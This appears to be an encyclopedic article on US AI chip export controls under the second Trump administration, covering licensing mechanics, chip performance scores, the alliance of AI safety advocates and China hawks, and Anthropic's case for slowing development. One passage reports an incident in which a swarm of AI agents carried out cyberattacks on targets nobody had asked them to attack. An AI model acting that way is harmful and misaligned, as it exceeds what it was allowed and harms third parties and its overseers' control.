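# AI safety advocates and chip export controls under the second Trump administration

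## Background: AI chips, export licences and the groups in the dispute

United States export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and certain other countries. The Biden administration introduced these controls in October 2022 and kept widening them until its last week in office. The second Trump administration, which began in January 2025, withdrew some of the rules and approved sales to China that other rules had blocked. Members of both parties in Congress responded with bills to restore limits.

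The controls brought together people with quite different aims. AI safety advocates, who seek policy to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, worked alongside China hawks, the officials, legislators and analysts who want to limit China's technological and military power, whatever they think of AI risk. The advocates needed these allies. A month before Trump returned to office, *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy 2024), reported that many Republicans regarded AI safety as an offshoot of a progressive agenda to censor right-wing speech. The same Republicans would listen to arguments about China. Much of what follows concerns whether chip controls were therefore the advocates' best way to reach the administration. The answer depends partly on what the chips do, who can make them and how a licence works.

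### Why large AI models take so many chips

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's output. Training essentially repeats one simple operation, multiplying two numbers and adding a third, an enormous number of times. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for computer graphics, can do thousands of these operations at once. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

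A US rule of January 2025 singled out AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Nvidia's H200, a chip important in this dispute, has a theoretical peak of about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. At that speed, one H200 would need some 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need about four months. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical peak. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

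Answering a question with a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute than training the model, but the demand is continuous. A company with millions of users needs large data centres for inference alone. Winter-Levy notes, however, that inference may need fewer cutting-edge chips than training does.

Very few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC in turn depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Each of these firms has know-how that a newcomer would take many years to build. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government blocks their export to China, which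 should in principle stop China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded early on that the United States and a few allies could withhold advanced chips and many of the inputs because they were the only producers. China has since produced its own AI chips, notably Huawei's Ascend line, but at the end of 2024 Winter-Levy still described Chinese yields, the share of usable chips in each batch, as low.

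### How a chip control works

The legal authority for chip export controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2019. The NDAA is a yearly defence bill that Congress nearly always passes, so legislators attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. Senators tried this route in 2025 with an amendment that would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips.

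The 2018 act authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations include a long list of controlled goods, and the entry for AI chips is 3A090. An exporter must check the item against the list, then consider the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other departments.

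Export licence rules depend on a chip's destination because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. China belongs to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the chip licence requirement to D:5 and two other groups that raise security concerns, D:1 and D:4, while exempting close partners. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most of the newly covered countries and a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau. The presumption of denial also applied to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever their data centres were, so it covered a Chinese firm building in Malaysia.

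Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still approve an application, so the presumption falls short of a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials start without a presumption and weigh each application against stated conditions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement. BIS predicted 100 more applications a year because firms would be more willing to apply.

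BIS can also act quickly. The 2018 act lets it issue a final rule without proposing it for public comment first, and it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by notifying it. The Wire China, a news magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that officials privately told Nvidia in August 2022 that its two best AI chips now needed licences. This was some weeks before any public rule. The same powers let a later administration loosen controls just as quickly, which is one reason to want the controls in statute.

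Besides controlling goods by type, BIS keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. The first Trump administration added Huawei in 2019, but the results were disappointing because suppliers argued that goods shipped from plants outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 BIS responded by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. The wider rule covered TSMC. Without such a rule, a control on AI chips would have little effect, because the chips come from Taiwan. Another weakness of the list is that it applies only to the organisations it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese consortium, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers.

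The October 2022 controls required licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make advanced chips, to anywhere in China rather than only to named companies. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips kept them just under the new limits. In October 2023 BIS revised the limits to cover both chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the revised limits.

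### Measuring a chip: the H20 and the H200

The revised limits rest on a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a short correction that reprints the whole chip entry:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

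The formula for TPP includes a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. TPP is therefore the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers in the calculation. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts both on one scale. BIS gives the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which give a score of 4,800. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

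Tom's Hardware lists the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion for the H200, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts performance without sparsity, which halves the H200's figure to about 990 trillion.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second, 16 bits, no sparsity | 148 | 989.5 |
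| TPP (the line above × 16) | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the figure at "almost 6x". The strictest tier of the control begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200 scores more than three times that. A lower tier begins at 2,400, which is 32 points above the H20's score.

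The H20 also had to stay below a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls under the control if its performance density reaches 3.2. At the H20's TPP, staying below that limit requires more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. Nvidia met this requirement by using the large piece of silicon from its H100 and reducing its performance.

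TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Inference depends heavily on that rate, and the H200's is only 1.2 times the H20's. The H20 is therefore weak for training but fairly good for running existing models. Much of the dispute over it in 2025 came from people considering only one of those two facts. BIS did include memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule, which allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits.

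### The groups in the dispute

The safety advocates who support controls include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group led by former congressman Brad Carson, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for keeping advanced chips out of China. In July 2025, ARI argued in a paper it circulated in Congress that the H20 was still among the best inference chips on the market, Axios reported.

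The China hawks come from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supported restricting Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and asked the Commerce Department for an explanation when the company announced that sales would resume.

Nvidia and other chip sellers want access to the Chinese market, and they found allies in the White House technology advisers, including David Sacks, the investor Trump chose to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Both groups argue that Chinese companies that build on American chips will keep depending on them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument to CNBC: "We want to keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack".

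Others worry about AI risk as much as ARI does but don't want to join the alliance. They fear that a policy promoted as a way to beat China will speed up a dangerous race and make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

AI safety advocates do not share a single position on chip exports. Even before Trump returned to office, Winter-Levy found that some safety arguments favoured keeping tight control of the technology, while promoters of international safety standards tended to prefer offering access in exchange for commitments.

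The administration was also divided. Winter-Levy's survey of the people around Trump in late 2024 included Elon Musk, who put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 percent, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted American open-source models to spread freely. The administration added 65 Chinese organisations to the Entity List during 2025 and restricted exports of the H20 chip, then allowed them. Some officials told The Wire China that the reversal reflected no strategy. They said the National Security Council had lost much of its expert staff and chip policy depended on whom the president had last spoken to. These officials were mostly unhappy with the outcome, but the sequence of decisions fits their account. A divided administration gives outside groups more officials to approach, but less assurance that any one official's promise will hold.

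### The order of events

BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025, days before Trump took office. In April the new administration required a licence to export the H20 chip, and in May it announced it was withdrawing the diffusion rule. By August it had approved H20 sales to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would also allow sales of the H200, and BIS put that decision into a rule on 15 January 2026, according to the legal news service JD Supra. Meanwhile, legislators from both parties were promoting bills to restore limits. A rule on remote access (renting chips in a data centre without owning or importing them) followed in November 2026, and the policy was still changing in early December.

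## Why AI safety advocates support chip export controls

AI safety advocates support chip controls partly because chips are the ingredient of AI that governments can most easily withhold. Developers need data, algorithms (the methods models use to learn from data) and computing power, which chips provide. Anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can send a copy abroad within minutes, but a chip has to be physically shipped, and the sender has to give it up.

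Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made this argument in detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and they credited T. Hwang (2018) as one of the first people to see how much compute mattered. They gave four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold from a buyer. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance, as BIS does with TPP. Finally, it comes from so few firms that a government with authority over them can control nearly the whole supply.

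According to Sastry and colleagues, a government can use compute to find out who is building powerful AI, to influence who gets to build it and how soon, and to enforce rules against dangerous projects. Export controls are mostly an attempt to influence who builds it. Their paper also covers an international chip registry, monitoring of the work that data centres do, and physical limits on linking chips together. It also lists changing the overall pace of AI progress, which Dario Amodei proposed more than two years later. Sastry and colleagues offered these policies only as illustrations and disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable.

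The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account of the US-China contest over AI, identifies this way of thinking about compute as one of two main sources of the US export controls. BIS issued the October 2022 controls sixteen months before Sastry and colleagues published, so their paper can only have supplied arguments for an existing policy.

Sastry and colleagues also listed ways governing compute could fail. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a given model needs. A small, specialised model can be dangerous without much compute. Buyers who can't get chips legally have a reason to smuggle them or build their own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues suggested, among other safeguards, that governments leave small-scale computing alone and periodically review which technologies they control.

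### From a lead in chips to safer AI

Keeping chips from China does not by itself make an American model any safer. A China hawk need not worry about this, but a safety advocate has to explain how the controls reduce the risk from AI. The usual explanation is that a lead over China gives American developers time, and it has three premises:

1. Export controls widen the lead in compute that US developers have over Chinese developers.
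2. A wider lead lets US developers slow down without Chinese developers overtaking them.
3. US developers do slow down, and they spend the time on safety.

Advocates call this kind of slowing down "pacing". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US rules, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level.

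Controls would fail to widen the lead if Chinese developers could get enough compute anyway, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making their own. They would also fail if a chip shortage pushed Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that US rules might be speeding up China's progress in this way. It appeared in January, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that had cost relatively little to train.

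Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training becomes more efficient, developers build better models rather than buy fewer chips. If an improvement cuts the cost of training a given model from $100 million to $50 million, a company with $100 million to spend trains a better one. American companies soon adopt the improvement too, and whoever has more chips stays ahead. This seems right for improvements that everyone learns about, but it would not hold if Chinese developers kept finding improvements that their American rivals could not copy.

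Chinese chip production could undermine the controls more seriously. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the US advantage in compute from six times to twelve times in 2027. For 2030, it estimates an advantage of seventeen times if Chinese chipmakers struggle to expand, but only five times if they do well.

The second premise concerns the lead in models, which can be small even when the lead in chips is large. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "even an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November he wrote that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, a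 delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei accepts this limit on how far democratic countries can pace themselves. A long slowdown therefore requires a wider lead or slower Chinese progress, and tighter chip controls might produce either.

However, Chinese developers might also slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they progress partly by following American companies closely. They train models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow in this way. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months,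 Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. On this account, China's chip shortage makes an American slowdown safer, but the United States could safely slow down somewhat even without tighter controls or an agreement with Beijing.

It's also unclear how anyone would know the lead was wide enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Without answers, a developer that doesn't want to slow down can always say the lead is still too small.

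*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, applies a formal two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. According to the column, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chip supply shrinks. This suggests that controls alone would leave Chinese developers trying as hard as before. It doesn't refute the advocates' argument, because controls could still keep the follower behind while it sprints.

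American developers decide whether to use the time gained from export controls for safety. Export licences don't require them to slow down, and a company could use a wider lead over China to make more money or build more powerful models sooner. Amodei wrote in November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses for safety risks falling behind a domestic rival long before a Chinese one.

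In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The argument that an American lead makes AI safer therefore depends on a law that slows every American developer, as well as on export controls. A China hawk who supports the controls may have no interest in such a law.

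### How Anthropic's case for controls changed

Amodei wanted tighter controls throughout 2025 and 2026, but his main reason changed. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. If China could not get them, he argued, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such systems. Otherwise it would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses.

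Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide a purchase of that size but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. He also wanted a ban on the H20, which was still legal to sell.

Amodei's January 2025 essay suggested that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. He presented this as a reason to get ahead and did not argue that a lead would let American developers go more slowly. By the end of 2026, he was asking Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

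Anthropic continued to base its case on national security over the following year. In testimony for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly. A week later, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China.

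Amodei attacked that decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. "I think this is crazy," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Analytics India Magazine reported that in a separate session he questioned the claim that the United States gains influence when other countries build on its chips. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he thought the United States was many years ahead of China in chipmaking, and noted that Nvidia was a major investor in his company. The comparison with nuclear weapons concerns what China might do with AI and has no bearing on how carefully an American company builds it.

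By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for a slowdown at home. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He wanted to use the slowdown for better testing, for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and for alignment (making a model's aims match human ones).

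His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each AI company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with governments such as China's. He also backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Besides protecting the lead, as before, the controls would now let American companies use some of it to proceed more cautiously.

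Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". According to InfoCom's Greek news report on the essay, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he called for blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending remote access from China to data centres. He argued that stricter controls would preserve the US lead and so give companies room to develop their models more carefully. He also endorsed three bills to tighten the controls, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

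Rhodium Group states the logic more bluntly than Amodei does: if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough that its development must be slowed, the United States can slow down only if China does too. Amodei's position is a little less strict in practice. As thezvi reads him, he also thinks the United States is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Anthropic has taken some without waiting for tighter controls.

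Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company would use the delay to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new leading model in research on future ones, except for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

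These are real sacrifices for a company with close competitors, and they are some evidence that at least one developer would give up some of a lead for safety. They are also small, since six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei described, and far less than the year or two he hoped for in September. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

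### Three aims and the policies that serve them

Advocates often defend chip controls as a way to keep powerful AI from the Chinese government, to preserve a means of checking whether China obeys a future agreement, and to stop people from stealing or misusing American models. A policy that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others.

| Policy | Main aim it serves | Effect on the other aims |
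|---|---|---|
| Licences for AI chips | Denying capability | Fewer chips on which to run a stolen model |
| Controls on chipmaking tools | Denying capability | Keeps the supply of chips in few hands, which makes them easier to count |
| Limits on remote access | Denying capability | Data centres have to find out who their customers are, which may expose some misuse |
| Location checks on chips | Denying capability and verifying an agreement | Little effect on theft or misuse |
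| Chip registry and workload monitoring | Verifying an agreement | Could reveal some forbidden uses |
| Security for model weights, action against distillation | Preventing theft and misuse | Makes it harder for Chinese developers to follow American ones |

Most of Amodei's requests in November 2026 were about denying capability. Protecting weights and algorithmic secrets and acting against distillation help prevent theft and misuse. Chip controls are a poor substitute for these measures, because a thief who takes a model's weights skips the training and needs chips only to run the model. Distillation likewise lets a Chinese developer benefit from training that an American company has already paid for. Companies can take some of these measures themselves. In September 2025, according to Chhabra, Anthropic became the only leading developer to refuse service to companies anywhere that are majority-owned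 by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions.

A location check shows whether a chip is within a certain distance of a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Officials could use these checks now to catch diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country barred from having them. If the United States and China later agreed to limit their AI development, inspectors could use the same checks to establish where each side's chips were.

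However, the agreements Amodei has in mind depend on knowing what chips are doing, which a location check would not reveal. His September essay set out four levels of coordination with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In between is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express column objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The workload monitoring Sastry and colleagues discuss would be closer to what such an agreement needs, but they warn that some techniques for governing compute still require fundamental research.

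Denying China capability can also make verification harder. American officials can require location checks on chips from Nvidia, but not on chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. If the controls lead Chinese companies to replace American chips with domestic ones, as Sastry and colleagues feared, the United States will be unable to check a growing share of China's compute. Amodei wants to block both chipmaking tools and chips, but an advocate who cared only about verification might prefer to block the tools and sell China a limited number of chips with built-in location checks. That would be close to the trade of access for commitments that Winter-Levy described.

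## Why China hawks support controls, and how the two groups worked together

China hawks support chip controls mainly because they expect China's military and intelligence services to use American chips. Their argument doesn't depend on AI safety, and many of them want American companies to develop AI faster. Safety advocates could still work with them because both groups wanted the Commerce Department to refuse the same sales.

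### The military argument

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the military case for controls at a hearing on 14 January 2026, the week BIS issued its H200 rule. He listed command and control, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and nuclear modernisation among the uses of advanced AI, and said an advantage in AI could decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

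Mast wanted Congress to review chip exports the way it reviews arms sales. His committee already examines sales of fighter jets, their engines and their missiles. He regarded Chinese buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent as contractors for the Chinese military. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who introduced the Senate version of Mast's bill, likewise spoke of an "arms race" whose winner would have military superiority over the rest of the world, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

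Some evidence suggests that the Chinese military wants these chips. The Free Press (2025) cited procurement records, reviewed by Business Insider, that showed the People's Liberation Army trying to buy Nvidia chips for weapons systems, including robotic dogs. The same article cited Cadence Design Systems, an American company that pleaded guilty to export violations. Its chip-design technology had passed through a sanctioned Chinese organisation and helped to simulate hypersonic missiles. However, a robotic dog needs very few chips, and a smuggler could supply them whatever BIS decided about large sales. The hawks' argument is stronger for uses that need thousands of chips, such as training a large model or running one to sift intelligence.

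The hawks also believe that China can't yet make enough good chips for itself. Mast claimed that if China tried to make 100 advanced chips, it would be lucky to get 30 that worked. Matt Pottinger, a senior White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told Mast's committee that China's limited chip production was the "crucial bottleneck" keeping the United States ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. He thought H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reported.

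John Moolenaar applied the same reasoning to the much weaker H20 when he objected to renewed sales in July 2025. His committee argued that the chip significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). He later called AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). Smith (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that has long supported controls, called the proposed H200 sales "a colossal mistake" on the day Trump announced them.

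### The commercial argument

The hawks expect selling chips to China to cost American companies more in the long run than it earns them now. Oren Cass, the founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, compared chip sellers to American businesses that had earlier transferred technology to China in the hope of a lasting place in its market. "They were duped, and then discarded as soon as China developed indigenous alternatives," he said.

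Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, agrees. In the committee's announcement of Banks's version of Mast's bill, she said that selling advanced chips to China was "bad in the short run and worse in the long run", because China would use the technology, copy it and then drive American companies out of business.

This seems to conflict with Mast's low opinion of Chinese chips. A country that gets 30 working chips out of 100 won't replace Nvidia soon. The two arguments are consistent only if they apply to different periods, with American chips helping Chinese AI companies today while Beijing builds up its own chipmakers whether or not the sales go ahead. Nvidia's revenue from China would then be temporary, and the United States would lose little by refusing it. The hawks mostly assume that sales won't delay the Chinese replacements, an assumption Nvidia disputes.

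Warren and Banks also argue that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers, which is true only while chips are scarce. Their GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first refusal. When the Senate passed it in October 2025, Warren said that small businesses and startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*.

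Some Democrats give reasons for controls that Republican hawks mention less often. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, told Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that China wanted the best chips for surveillance and for persecuting the Uyghurs as well as for its military. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale*, Warren suggested that Trump had cleared one set of sales to please Xi Jinping or Nvidia's chief executive. Opposition to controls was also bipartisan. Semafor reported that Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had jointly warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions".

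### How "America First" came into it

Republican hawks wanted to stop chip sales that a Republican president had approved. They handled this conflict partly by presenting controls as Trump's own policy. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks' office announced that his bill "codifies" the president's restrictions (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). When Cass testified to Mast's committee, his main message was that denying compute to adversaries was a matter of national security. He then admitted that he had copied the words from the administration's own AI plan.

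Banks also used Trump's slogan. He said on *War Room*, the podcast of former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, that nothing was more "America First" than "making sure that our chips don't go to our enemies", as *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reported.

Bannon gave Banks an audience, but Banks's remark doesn't show what Bannon thought about chip sales. His views on AI are clearer. A spring 2025 UnHerd essay on the factions around Trump quoted his prediction of a superintelligence far more powerful than human beings and placed him on the populist right. That faction distrusts the AI companies and, unlike many hawks, wants to avoid a cold war with China. The essay also described American Compass as a group that speaks for the faction's workers. The alliance against chip sales therefore included some conservatives who worried about AI for their own reasons.

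Safety advocates also used the slogan "America First", which ARI and American Compass jointly applied to the GAIN AI Act in September 2025. MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, saying that in the Senate it was "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first". The slogan was a sensible answer to Nvidia, which was dismissing the bill's supporters as AI "doomers". But it also committed ARI to the view that American companies should have more chips and use them to stay ahead, an odd position for anyone who may later want those companies to slow down.

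### Where the two groups' aims differ

| | Safety advocates | China hawks |
|---|---|---|
| What they fear | A catastrophe caused by advanced AI, whoever builds it; some also fear Chinese dominance | Chinese military and economic dominance |
| What they would accept from China | Talks on AI safety and limits that each side can check | Purchases of weaker chips, if the military won't benefit |
| Whether they want limits on American developers | Amodei wants limits in law | Mast and Banks want American dominance in AI; some hawks might accept security testing |

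Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports talks with Beijing but opposes chip sales. It has applauded reports of planned US-China discussions on AI safety and published a poll in which Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI, according to the news page that carries its *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The hawks' bills have narrower requirements. The version that Banks introduced in spring 2026 would require the Commerce Department to certify that a buyer would not support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work, but it would not require China to promise anything about how safely it develops AI.

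The two groups disagree most about how fast American developers should move. Amodei's reason for slowing down is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to improve other AI. Mast, who took this as a reason to speed up, told his committee that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" and ended his speech by calling for "AI acceleration". Banks's bill, in the form included in the Senate's defence bill, would require the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

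Hawks may not all agree with Mast. An UnHerd essay divided them into those who want to speed up America and those who want to obstruct China, and argued that the more an official fears AI itself, the more obstruction appeals to them. Obstructive hawks might support national security testing of American models. In the most extreme version of this position, the United States would restrain its own work on superintelligence in return for a verifiable agreement. This is close to what Amodei now wants, but the essay named no official who held the view.

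### What the joint letters contain

ARI's leaders and China hawks signed at least four joint letters between July 2025 and June 2026. The letters are better evidence of cooperation than matching opinions, because two groups can want the same policy without speaking to each other.

ARI first acted alone, asking Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, on 11 April 2025 to restrict the H20 immediately (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Carson, the only signatory, pointed out that Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s, and said the chips would help them develop frontier models. He also said a restriction would give the administration "additional leverage" in its trade dispute with China. This was a risky argument for an opponent of chip sales, because a restriction provides leverage only if the government is willing to lift it in exchange for something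 else. The administration required a licence for the H20 that month, but the timing alone doesn't show that ARI influenced the decision.

The coalition appeared on 28 July, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. Twenty people wrote to Lutnick asking him to reverse course, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published their letter. The signatories included:

- Pottinger and two other former National Security Council officials, David Feith and Liza Tobin
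- Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank
- Mark Montgomery and Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank
- Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, who co-wrote the research that the letter cites on the H20's strength in inference

Neither the letter nor ARI's announcement of it names the organiser. But Carson and Cass signed first and second, and the other eighteen names follow alphabetically. This order and ARI's role as publisher suggest that the two men led the effort and that ARI probably did much of the work.

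The signatories gave Lutnick four reasons. The H20 was better at inference than the H100, a chip the administration already restricted, and inference was behind the latest gains in AI. Every H20 used components and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers. China's military would benefit, because Beijing's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion" adapts commercial technology for military use. A reversal would also weaken export controls in general and might encourage China to demand more. The signatories concluded, "This is not a question of trade. It is a question of national security." Only three months earlier, Carson had stressed the advantages for trade.

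MacKenzie published statements from Carson and Cass together in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*. Carson discussed military uses, while Cass discussed the national interest and multinational corporations' share prices. The only danger from AI that either man mentioned was a Chinese lead.

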